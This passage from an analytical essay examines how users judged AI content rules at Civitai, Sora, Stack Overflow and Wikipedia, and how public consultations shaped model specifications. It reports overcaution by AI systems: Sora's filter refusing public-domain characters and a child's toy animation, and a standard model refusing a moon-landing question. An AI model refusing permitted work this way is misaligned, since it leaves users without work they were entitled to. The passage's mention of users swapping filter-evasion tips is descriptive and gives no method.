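Blaming an outsider also hides the company's own choices. The January demand was to remove adult content altogether. In May, Civitai instead deleted all content depicting real people, even fully clothed, and kept most of the pornography. Perhaps the new partners made different demands from the old ones. Or Civitai may have had some freedom to choose which creators to restrict, and preferred to protect those who made adult content. Users could not tell which, because they never saw the demands.

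No survey seems to have asked Civitai's users how they judged the 2025 rules, so the evidence has to come from what they did and from research on other platforms. By blaming the payment firms, Civitai probably made users more willing to forgive the company but less willing to accept the rule. Users who think a rule rests only on a bank's caution have little reason to follow it when nobody is checking, and the archive grew under these conditions. But an archive might have appeared even if a named, accountable body had written the unwanted rule, since people were going to lose thousands of files either way.

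### One catalogue, two sites

In October 2025, Civitai regained card payments by turning Civitai Green, a version limited to safe-for-work content, into a separate site that took cards through the payment company Stripe. Users could no longer spend Blue Buzz, the type of Buzz they earn for free, on adult pictures. Civitai promised in a post that the main site would remain "freedom-first" and that this "won't change".

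That promise lasted about six months. In April 2026 Civitai moved its full catalogue and adult community to a new address, civitai.red, where users pay in cryptocurrency, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a page by Sogni, a competitor that hopes to attract Civitai's users. The original site, civitai.com, now excludes adult material. Creators of adult material can still publish it on the new site, an option ChatGPT's adult users did not get, but Civitai could not keep its promise about the main site while it depended on outside payment processors.

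The company described its moderation in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), an article on its site: "We publish our policies. We explain our changes." Its later updates, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), show what was missing. Until August 2026, a creator whose work was removed learned only that it had broken the terms of service, even though the moderator had recorded which rule. Some notices accused people of violations when moderators had only found an article too thin. In September, Civitai fixed a fault that had left appeals about deleted items pending forever. In October, it added appeals within the site. The notes mention "free appeals" and refunds of fees, so creators apparently have to pay after using up an allowance.

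Civitai could have made these easy improvements before the ban, without any payment firm's consent. According to the release notes, civitai.red dropped its rule against sexual content involving mind-altered states in September 2026, though it still forbade drugs and non-consent in such content. This is one of the few signs that the April 2025 rules were partly negotiable, at least on a site that did not take cards.

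Users take part in enforcement through Knights of New Order, a game started in May 2025 in which they rate images and can earn Buzz. Civitai reports millions of ratings a month and describes the game as a way to learn from its community where to draw the lines. Rating images against categories they didn't choose gives users much less influence than being consulted on the categories would, but it can help the company notice its filter's mistakes.

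### The people in the pictures

This section has so far mostly covered acceptance among people who lost models, but the people depicted in the models had no say in the earlier, looser rules either. Wagner and Cetinic used language models to identify 8,243 individuals from the names of the adapters. That is certainly an undercount, because the method can identify only people with some public record. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded "Celebrity" models, and that one of them had uploaded 975. There were therefore at least roughly three people depicted for every uploader, and a poll of the site's users would have left out nearly all of the people depicted.

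Of the 2,083 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues examined by hand, 96% imitated women, and on Civitai those models received 98% of the downloads. One woman whose model was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an openly pornographic one. These low figures are weak evidence that most of the models were harmless, because the site banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders good reason to leave such tags off. If satire, fan art and portraits had been the main uses, men would surely have made up much more than 2% of the downloads, since many politicians, athletes and film stars are men.

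Wagner and Cetinic note that the harm sexual fakes do to the people they show ranges from a nuisance to suicide and, in some settings, murder. These people cannot avoid the harm by leaving the site, because they never used it. Before the ban, Civitai let people ask for their likeness to be removed, but this helped only those who knew that a model of them existed. Judged by explanation, consistency, correction and voice, the old arrangement treated the people depicted much worse than the new one treated creators.

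Creators have some legitimate claims against so broad a ban. People who drew a film character, caricatured a politician or trained a model on their own face lost their work despite doing nothing wrong. The case for deleting a picture is much weaker than the case for deleting a model, because anyone can judge whether a finished picture is harmful, but a model can produce any number of pictures that nobody at Civitai will see. A narrower rule could have kept harmless pictures and removed the models, or allowed models when the person depicted had agreed. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which could let some of the models return.

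The acceptance that matters most here is that of the person depicted. Her consent removes the main objection to a model, and creators' approval can't replace it. Creators' opinions still matter in practice, because people who resent a rule are more likely to keep copies of the models. Civitai might have persuaded a few of them by explaining what the models did to the women they depicted. In its notice, the company mentioned identity misuse and non-consensual imagery only as legislators' concerns, and it reminded users that it had often spoken of "the value of likeness content". Wagner and Cetinic also criticize Civitai for treating the ban mainly as a matter of compliance.

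Journalists, legislators and payment firms brought about the ban, but none of them acted under a procedure that the women depicted could have started. The payment firms had also objected to content involving hypnosis and diapers, so relying on them to protect anybody would be unwise. In June 2026 neither the United States nor Britain had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools that make sexual fakes, although Britain had passed one. Until such a law applies, a woman who finds a model of herself on Hugging Face has to report it to the company and wait for it to act.

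## Sora: the 2025 copyright block

OpenAI allowed copyrighted characters in its video app Sora for about three days, whereas Civitai had allowed models of real people for more than two years before banning them. Few Sora users can have built up much in that time, yet many were furious when OpenAI blocked the characters. The app closed less than seven months after its launch. Some users had said the restrictions made it worthless, but the download figures and OpenAI's costs mostly point to other causes.

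### Three days of permission

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, on September 30, 2025, along with an app where people could post the results to a feed much like TikTok's. A feature called cameos let users record their own face and voice and choose who could put them into a video. At first the app was available only by invitation in the United States and Canada.

Sora 2 let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners objected. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) describes a video that put Ronald McDonald in an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. According to Reuters, OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies about this policy only in the week before the launch. *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the company would not accept a blanket request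 covering all of a studio's work. Users quickly made videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario, including an offensive one of SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora update #1*, on his personal blog, that owners would get "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the rule that people had to opt in before anyone could use their faces. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, like most of the press, describes this as a switch to an opt-in system. Altman never quite stated that a character would be unavailable until its owner agreed, so users had to infer this.

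Some characters were unavailable even before the post. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Sora 2* reports that about 48 hours after the launch, Paul Roetzer, who runs the institute, asked the app for Batman at a baseball game and then for Harry Potter. It refused both, although its feed was full of Pokémon, *South Park* and *Star Wars*. Warner Bros. made the films of both characters, so a single studio's opt-out could explain the refusals, but Roetzer had no way of knowing whether it did.

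Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* presents the switch as a response to the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios. But the association made its public demand on October 6, three days after Altman's post, so that demand can't have caused the switch, though studios may well have complained in private.

### Characters that nobody owns

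On Saturday, October 4, users noticed that the app was refusing far more of their prompts. One asked on Reddit whether OpenAI had just changed the content policy, and almost 300 people replied within days, including one who said 90% of requests were blocked. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* found that the filter also blocked characters in the public domain, including Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse. When the reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, the app refused because the video might break "our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content".

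This message is better than a bare error code because it shows the user which kind of rule is involved. But it doesn't identify the content or its owner, and the Dracula of the 1897 novel has no owner. Similarity is also a broader test than infringement. Disney's later version of Pooh and many film versions of Dracula are still protected, so a filter that checks for resemblance would have trouble telling them from the public-domain originals. Some users also thought their parodies were fair use, the American exception that permits certain unlicensed copying. Courts find fair use hard to judge, and a filter could hardly do so in a few seconds.

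Altman had warned of some "edge cases of generations that get through that shouldn't" but wrote nothing about harmless videos that the filter would block. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how often its safeguards wrongly blocked harmless material, with rates from 0.9% for extremism to 5.4% for self-harm. However, none of its six categories is copyright, and the rates cover only the check on finished videos, not prompts blocked earlier. Users therefore had no official figure to compare with the 90%, which came from one annoyed person who may have been asking mostly for famous characters.

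Harmless requests also failed outside the app. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, GunnarAndRiby described trying to animate their son's teddy bear and toy rabbit for a homemade game. The cheaper version of Sora 2 made the video, but the more expensive one returned a message that the moderation system had blocked the request, without giving a reason. The parent could not tell whether the two versions used different filters or had produced different videos.

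### Martin Luther King Jr. and the dead

OpenAI had promised at launch to "take measures to block depictions of public figures" other than those who had recorded a cameo. But dead public figures appeared all over the feed, including Michael Jackson, John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. Combs writes in *Innovation or digital deception?* that some of the King videos were racist. Others were protests against the copyright filter. 404 Media describes one in which King's dream is that Sora will "stop being so strict".

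On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was pausing the use of his likeness (*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, 2025). In their joint statement, they acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but left the final decision to families (Graves, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, 2025). OpenAI acted only after family estates and an actors' union objected (NPR, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app*, 2026).

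For about two weeks, Sora gave cartoon characters more protection than dead people. OpenAI now required the owner's consent before users could generate SpongeBob, but they could still generate King until his children's representatives complained. The estate had a strong case on the merits because King could not object, the people making the videos lost nothing of their own when they stopped, and some of the videos used his face to promote the racism he had fought. But the procedure was weak because it depended on an estate with the fame and resources to get OpenAI's attention.

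The rule remained vague even after that. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), published in February, excluded deceased public figures from the feed "in contexts where their likeness is not permitted for use" but did not list those contexts. The previous October, Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had called assessing likeness a hard problem and complained that OpenAI was not open about how it did so.

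### Who had a say

OpenAI treated three groups very differently during these weeks.

| | Copyright owners | People shown in videos | Users making videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Studios and agencies heard in the week before launch | Users chose whether to record a cameo; estates had no choice at first | Most learned of the block when the app refused a prompt |
| Control over the rule | Could opt out, then had to give permission | Could set limits on a cameo or withdraw it | None |
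| Remedy | Takedown requests | Could delete or report videos of their cameo | Could appeal account warnings; no clear route for a refused prompt |

Altman quickly gave a reason for the block, but his post was mainly addressed to copyright owners. He told them that characters in users' videos could be valuable as "interactive fan fiction" and offered to share revenue with those who took part. He didn't tell users which characters they could still use, which was what they most needed to know. Altman wrote that he had taken feedback from users too, but neither of the two changes he announced answered a user request.

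He told everybody only to expect "a very high rate of change". This was honest, and a company that has just released a new kind of product will learn things that justify changing its rules. But it also meant nobody could rely on a rule for longer than a week or so. Some changes loosened the rules. OpenAI restricted uploads of photorealistic pictures of people at launch, but by March 2026 users could animate photos of family and friends if they confirmed those people had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*.

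In the system card, OpenAI promised to notify users of "enforcement actions" and give them "an opportunity to respond", which probably covered penalties and removed videos but not refused prompts. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* likewise explains how to appeal a warning through a link in the notification email. The launch post's section on "recourse" is about reporting other people's videos.

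The clearest example of a user disputing a single refusal involves OpenAI's image generator. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a paying customer describes a blocked fashion picture. The error message invited the customer to contact the help centre and quote a request number, but the customer found no form there, and the support chatbot eventually replied that there was no formal appeal. Another forum member suggested asking the chatbot for a human, so a persistent customer might have reached one. This is one customer's account of a different tool, but Sora's users also complained of having no formal appeal.

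Copyright owners deserved more influence than users because they had rights over the characters and users did not. Users also had some interest in the block, since an intellectual property lawyer whom Roetzer consulted said they could be liable for generating protected characters unless OpenAI had a licence that covered them. Consulting users probably would not have restored characters such as Pikachu, and should not have. But users knew best which innocent prompts were failing, and OpenAI could have collected their reports and published what it fixed without giving up any owner's rights.

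Users could control how their own faces were used in finer detail than most filters allow. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* reports that Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said people could write instructions for their cameos, such as keeping them out of political videos.

### Granting a freedom and withdrawing it

People usually mind losing something more than never having had it, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. If OpenAI had blocked famous characters from the beginning, users would have had the same tool in mid-October and might well have found it rather dull, but they would not have spent three days learning what it could do without the block. If people judge a refusal against what they expected, as Zheng and colleagues' chatbot experiment suggests, Sora's first feed had led users to expect a great deal. One user wrote on Reddit's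 OpenAI forum that playing with copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun".

The reversal also gave users a reason to distrust explanations. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Sora Is in Serious Trouble*, quotes a Reddit user who thought OpenAI always worked this way: "Let people have fun for a day or two and then just start censoring". On this view, OpenAI used the characters to attract users and get the app to the top of the App Store, which it reached in two days. Roetzer similarly argued that OpenAI was rushing to answer Google's video model Veo 3 and must have known that owners would object.

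Nothing published shows that OpenAI planned the withdrawal. Altman seems to have thought that many copyright owners would welcome the attention, and he told a podcast that some worried their characters would appear too rarely. He may have misjudged the owners. Either way, users who suspect that OpenAI lured them in will probably take its next explanation as an excuse, even if it is true.

Because OpenAI handed out invitations gradually, only some users had the freedom to make videos of copyrighted characters. Someone who joined in the second week could see the videos earlier users had made of these characters but was refused when trying to make one. BGR's *OpenAI's Sora App Is A Massive Hit* notes that the restrictions could be very limiting "unless you're early". Creators are good at comparing their treatment with other people's, and they could see the difference in the feed. Deleting the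 earlier videos would have been more consistent, but it would also have destroyed people's work.

OpenAI could have launched with the characters blocked and added them as owners agreed, so that users only gained characters over time. It did later reach such an agreement with Disney. A launch without the characters would have drawn less attention, though, and might have given OpenAI less evidence of demand to persuade owners.

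Users complained loudly but don't seem to have been deeply upset. They made protest videos, some starring Lego figures, and a few announced they had cancelled subscriptions. None of the reactions journalists quoted resembles the distress of Replika's users, who had spent months or years with their companions. People probably find losing a freedom more painful the longer they have had to build something on it.

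### Ratings and comments

People downloaded the Sora app more than a million times in under five days, but by the second week of October it had a rating of 2.9 stars out of five, and BGR later found it at 2.8. The low rating may reflect more than dislike of the filter. BGR points to the invitation code that users needed, and someone who couldn't get in could have left one star without ever encountering the filter. The average could also hide a split in opinion. If every rating were either one star or five, an average of 2.9 would mean that nearly half the raters had given five.

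Complaints inside the app give a better idea of why users objected. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Two researchers sorted the comments into themes, including disputes over the rules. Commenters wrote that the filter stopped innocent videos, that it forbade things it had allowed the day before, that videos vanished without explanation and that there was no appeal. The last three complaints closely match three elements of fair procedure, namely consistency, explanation and appeal, though nobody had asked the commenters about fairness.

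Shen and colleagues conclude that many users objected to the opacity of moderation and not to moderation itself. The comments they quote fit that reading, except one from a commenter who wanted OpenAI to "Remove all content violations". But the paper doesn't count how many comments made each complaint, so it gives little evidence for "many". Users who lost a favourite character may also ask for transparency because it seems more respectable than asking for the character back.

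Other commenters shared ways to get around the filter. The researchers write that users treated the restrictions as puzzles to solve. In the same comment sections, people criticized one another for using celebrities' faces without consent, disrespecting the dead and making real people appear to say things they never said. OpenAI's rules also discouraged most of these uses, so the critics were defending part of the policy that others were evading.

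The evasion tips that name a target name a television cartoon, whereas the rebukes concern real people. This suggests that users may have seen a studio's claim to a character as the company's problem and a person's claim to their face as a moral matter. If so, they accepted particular rules as legitimate rather than OpenAI's authority as a whole, and a company that enforced both kinds of claim with the same filter and the same notice would have wasted some of its support. But the paper can't show whether the same people shared tips and rebuked others. Some users may just have liked to beat the filter while others disapproved.

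This sample can show that a complaint exists but not how common it is. The researchers chose videos with at least ten comments each, or at least 410 in all, and kept 254 after excluding very short ones. They looked only at comments in English, and people who had already left the app over the filter were not there to comment. OpenAI also ran comments through its classifiers, so some of the angriest may have been missing. Several commenters suspected that others were bots, which the researchers could not check.

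### Did the restrictions ruin Sora?

Sora's downloads kept rising for about six weeks after the copyright block, which suggests that the block did not ruin the app. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. Weekly downloads tracked by another firm, Sensor Tower, peaked at 1.39 million in mid-November and fell to 326,800 by the end of the year, according to Fudan University.

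The release of an Android version in November contributed to that month's peak and could have hidden a decline among iPhone users. Downloads also measure how many people try an app but are a poor guide to how many stay, and a filter should do most of its damage after people have tried the app. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Sora grew to about a million users, dropped quickly to around 500,000 and never recovered. The drop is consistent with people leaving because of the filter, but equally consistent with people getting bored of a novelty, and The Decoder puts much of the blame on competition. Separating these causes would require knowing whether people who joined before the block left faster than people who joined after it, and OpenAI has not published such figures.

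Sora still had many users when it closed. Sensor Tower put its monthly users at 4.7 million in March 2026, against 7.8 million for the Chinese video generator Kling, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026). The *Journal*'s figure of 500,000 is much lower, presumably because it covers a period shorter than a month. Kling's lead might be partly due to its content rules, but *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites industry sources who said Sora had fallen behind rival models in quality.

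OpenAI attributed the closure to the cost of computing. It wanted a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute", according to a statement in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). Altman's October post, written before the closure, supports this explanation, although a company closing a troubled product has an interest in giving a reason that sounds strategic. He wrote that people were generating far more video than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from it.

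The size of the loss supports this too. A million dollars a day is about $30 million a month, or more than $6 for each of the 4.7 million people who used Sora in March. Most new users would have added to the loss unless they paid, so if the filter drove people away, it saved OpenAI money, and a looser filter that attracted more users would have increased the loss.

Copyright still played some part. The Decoder lists copyright trouble among Sora's problems, along with worries inside OpenAI that low-quality, attention-seeking videos would damage its brand. The copyright trouble came from allowing the characters, and a less restricted Sora would have had more of it. The block may have spoiled the app for some users, as they believed, but the evidence doesn't support the larger claim that it killed Sora.

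OpenAI announced the closure on March 24, 2026, the day after its post about animating family photos. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), it promised details on how people could keep their videos. The app and website closed on April 26, and the service for developers on September 24. Users had about a month to prepare, far more warning than before the copyright block, but this time they were losing the app entirely. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* explained how to export videos before the company deleted the data. Users could spend their remaining credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but this was of little use to people who had bought them to make videos.

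## Public consultations and volunteer vetoes over AI rules

OpenAI gave Sora's users no control over the copyright block, but about a month before releasing Sora 2 it had published the results of a consultation in which about 1,000 people judged how its chatbots should behave. Anthropic had published a similar exercise in 2023. Both companies asked a cross-section of the public and kept the final decision for themselves. Unpaid volunteers on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, by contrast, forced changes to AI plans, partly because the sites depend on their work. The volunteers got more of what they wanted than the people consulted did, though the consultations reached a wider range of people.

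### Principles from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to prefer replies that fit a written list of principles. The company compiled its list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether members of the public could write such a list instead.

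A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though it could not match it by race. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this screen had produced poor data. Participants then used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that the training could not meet. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

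Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second, so a statement with broad overall support could still be excluded. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about three quarters of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement that both groups liked equally needed about 85% support in each. The researchers set the cut-off by taking the best-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

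*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring partly answers this objection because it lets a large minority keep a principle out, but it doesn't protect a small one. If 3% of each group wrote fiction with AI and all of them opposed a principle that everybody else supported, the principle would still score 0.94. The researchers did not recruit active creators as a group, so a sample of this size may well have included only a few dozen of them.

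Such a high bar also favours principles that hardly anyone disputes. The public constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and about half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. People disagree much more about how violent or sexual a story may be, so a rule on that would probably have struggled to reach the cut-off. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so nobody had to say which should take priority when two conflict, as creative freedom and harm prevention often do.

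The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the public version showed less bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained the evidence, while the standard version refused to answer. But on political questions, the public version seems to have refused more often. The researchers chose prompts likely to bring out differences, so examples like the moon landing cannot show how often the two models diverged.

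Huang and colleagues cite the argument that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process was fair. But their tests covered ability, bias, political opinions, helpfulness and harm, not whether anybody saw the public model as more legitimate or how often either model refused harmless fiction. The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic was using the standard constitution to train Claude.

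### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step towards broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a consultation of about the same size. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States, and all could read English.

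Without reading the Spec, each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts with four possible replies to each, ranked the replies and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, which OpenAI concedes is open to different readings. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

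OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. A reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported the changes. Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy and existing product plans. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

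According to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI adopted a change clarifying that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. The summary says OpenAI rejected more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also says the company put off allowing erotica for adults, although a large share of participants supported allowing it and the company said doing so was consistent with its earlier intentions.

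The consultation therefore had little effect on the limit that many creators most wanted to change. That October, Altman promised to allow erotica, a plan OpenAI later shelved. His promise may have owed more to competition than to the survey, since rivals such as xAI had already introduced sexual chatbots (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had some reason for caution, because participants had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence, but public support does not seem to have decided the matter at any stage.

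The prompts included creative requests. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces one for "a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini". OpenAI says its participants varied in age, gender, race, education and AI use, but does not mention trying to include people who regularly write or make art with its tools.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released about 15,000 criteria that the participants had rated or written for judging replies. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. When they tested the criteria on new replies, the resulting scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs but predicted individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time (guessing would get 50%). Many of the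 replies were rewrites of one another, so some choices were probably between nearly equal options. Still, a rule can suit a crowd on average and disappoint many of its members, probably including people who use chatbots in unusual ways.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments have final approval. The company says that public feedback has led to many changes. But the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A creator could therefore persuade OpenAI to change the Spec and still face the same filter outside the model.

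Models can also lag behind the Spec. In *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT refused erotica even in creative contexts where the April 2025 Spec seemed to permit it, and invited other users to vote. The user may have been reading the Spec generously, as the February version had a rule headed "Don't respond with erotica or gore". Votes on the forum did not oblige OpenAI to act.

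### The Stack Overflow strike

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is the largest of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. Users gain moderation powers as they earn points for useful contributions, and each community elects a few moderators with wider authority. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied the 2023 strike in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, using 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees.

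When ChatGPT came out, newcomers to Stack Overflow started posting its answers to earn points quickly, often without checking them. The site temporarily banned such answers in December 2022, and the company that runs it then left the decision to the volunteers on each of its sites, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). On May 29, 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop acting on suspected AI posts except in very narrow circumstances. The public policy it announced the next day differed from these instructions, which moderators could not share.

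Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines* (2023) reports Stack Overflow's claim that moderators had been over-policing suspected AI posts. Moderators took this as an accusation that they trusted unreliable detection software and were driving newcomers away. They said they relied mainly on their own rules of thumb. If the company was right, it was protecting people from false positives. The volunteers wanted more freedom to remove posts, whereas creators protesting against filters usually want companies to block less.

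The strike began on June 5. Fifteen of Stack Overflow's 24 moderators were taking part the next day, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023), and strikers had switched off SmokeDetector, a volunteer-run tool that catches spam. They wanted the company to retract the policy, publish the private instructions and consult the community before making major changes. The company had also stopped releasing its "data dump", a free copy of the network's questions and answers, which made contributors angrier.

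Negotiators reached an agreement on August 2, and the organisers called off the strike on August 7, after nine weeks. Moderators had voted 50 to 0 to end it, and a poll of the wider community also favoured ending it, by 130 to 7. Moderators could again remove suspected AI posts that showed one strong sign or several weak ones from an agreed list. The company published the private instructions and promised to keep the data free for individuals, though DevClass notes that it could still charge firms building language models. The company also promised to ask for feedback before making significant software changes, and to give moderators at least seven business days to review any binding policy for the whole network.

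Moderators gained time to object to policies and seek revisions, but this was less than a veto because they apparently had no vote to reject them. Their real power was the threat of another strike. That threat was strongest on Stack Overflow, where one interviewee said the moderators' queues would fill up immediately if they stopped work.

The moderators were not as open with the people they moderated. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, another study of the strike, notes that the settlement introduced confidential heuristics, the signs that moderators look for in a suspected AI post. The strikers' representatives had asked for some secrecy, presumably because posters could use the full list to disguise AI answers. AI companies are vague about their filters for much the same reason. Moderators must be able to justify a removal if the author appeals, but the author may not learn exactly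 why the answer looked like AI.

Wu and colleagues argue that the AI policy set off the strike but was not its underlying cause. Contributors repeatedly mentioned 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning or a clear reason. A former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company. This supports the procedural explanation, but the evidence comes largely from people committed to the network. The researchers also recruited partly through a chat server set up for the strike, so people who had welcomed the new policy may have been less likely to speak to them.

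The conflict continued after the settlement. In 2024 the company made a deal with OpenAI and banned some users who deleted their answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training data, according to *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. That July it changed the data dumps in ways that users said made the content harder to archive. Some contributors had moved to Codidact, a much smaller non-profit site with a similar design. One interviewee told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

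### Wikipedia's paused summaries

Wikipedia's editors stopped an AI feature much faster. On June 2, 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, proposed showing readers AI-written summaries. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia halts AI summaries test after backlash* describes a planned two-week trial for mobile users who opted in, with summaries written by Aya, an open-weight model from Cohere. Editors filled the discussion page with objections, and several wrote only "yuck". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who warned of "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation.

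By June 13 the Foundation had paused the project. 404 Media describes an experiment that had already shown summaries to users, whereas Lee (2025), in *Wikimedia pauses AI summaries trial after backlash*, describes a trial still at the planning stage. The two accounts may refer to different tests, because Heise's *Wikipedia* mentions an earlier experiment with a small number of people. Heise also reports that the Foundation did not cancel the project and said it would return to the subject.

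Some editors criticised the lack of advance information, so part of the dispute was about procedure. But most of the quoted objections concern accuracy and reputation, and earlier notice probably would not have won over someone who thought the summaries would ruin Wikipedia. The Foundation seems to have given way without a strike because it depends on the editors' goodwill.

Readers had no comparable influence, although the feature was for them. Participants in the earlier experiment had trusted the summaries and reacted more positively than the Foundation expected. But the test was small, and people can trust inaccurate summaries. Editors are also better placed than most readers to spot errors. Still, a few hundred committed volunteers can stop a feature that millions of readers might have liked.

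### Communities that write their own AI rules

Some subreddits also write rules about AI-generated posts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* contrasts these community rules, which Lloyd and colleagues mapped, with the policies it studied at 40 social media platforms. Just over two thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI material. Rules on ownership and earnings were less common and appeared mainly on sites for creative work or sharing knowledge.

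Wu and colleagues summarise other research on Reddit moderators, which found that AI-generated posts lowered the quality of discussions, increased moderators' unpaid work and could weaken a community's social value. So a subreddit's ban on AI images may protect moderators' time as well as members' tastes. The ban also does fairly little harm to the maker of an image, since the image still exists and another subreddit may welcome it, whereas a generation filter prevents the image from being made.

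Each Stack Exchange site writes its own rules within a common code of conduct. A company could similarly let a horror-writing group and a group for children's stories set different limits on its AI tool within its overall policy. The volunteers who ran such groups would know more than the company about what their members were trying to write, but they could also be unfair, so members would need a way to appeal.

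The volunteers' leverage would be harder to reproduce. Stack Overflow filled up with spam when its moderators stopped work, but a generation filter keeps working when creators protest. Creators mainly contribute money, attention and, on sites such as Civitai, the models that other people come for, all of which they could withhold. Civitai's users could also stop rating images, and the company would lose information it uses to set its content limits. But someone who uses a chatbot alone has little to withhold except a subscription.

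### Is consultation just decoration?

According to Wu and colleagues, feedback forms and user polls risk being symbolic unless users also have a formal role in changing the rules. OpenAI's consultation is open to this criticism because the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept, and the adopted change that OwnYourAI describes is a clarification. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, participants got some process control and no decision control. A company can also cite a survey as evidence of public support while ignoring the parts it dislikes.

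The best objection to these consultations and vetoes is that the people with power over a rule are often unrepresentative of those it affects. The Stack Exchange network has more than 100 million visitors a month, but 137 people voted in the community poll on ending the strike. A random or representative sample can include people who lack the time or confidence to organise. Representation matters even more for filters, because a service's keenest users could approve a rule that harms people outside it. A vote of Civitai's uploaders, for example, might have approved a rule that harmed the women depicted by their models.

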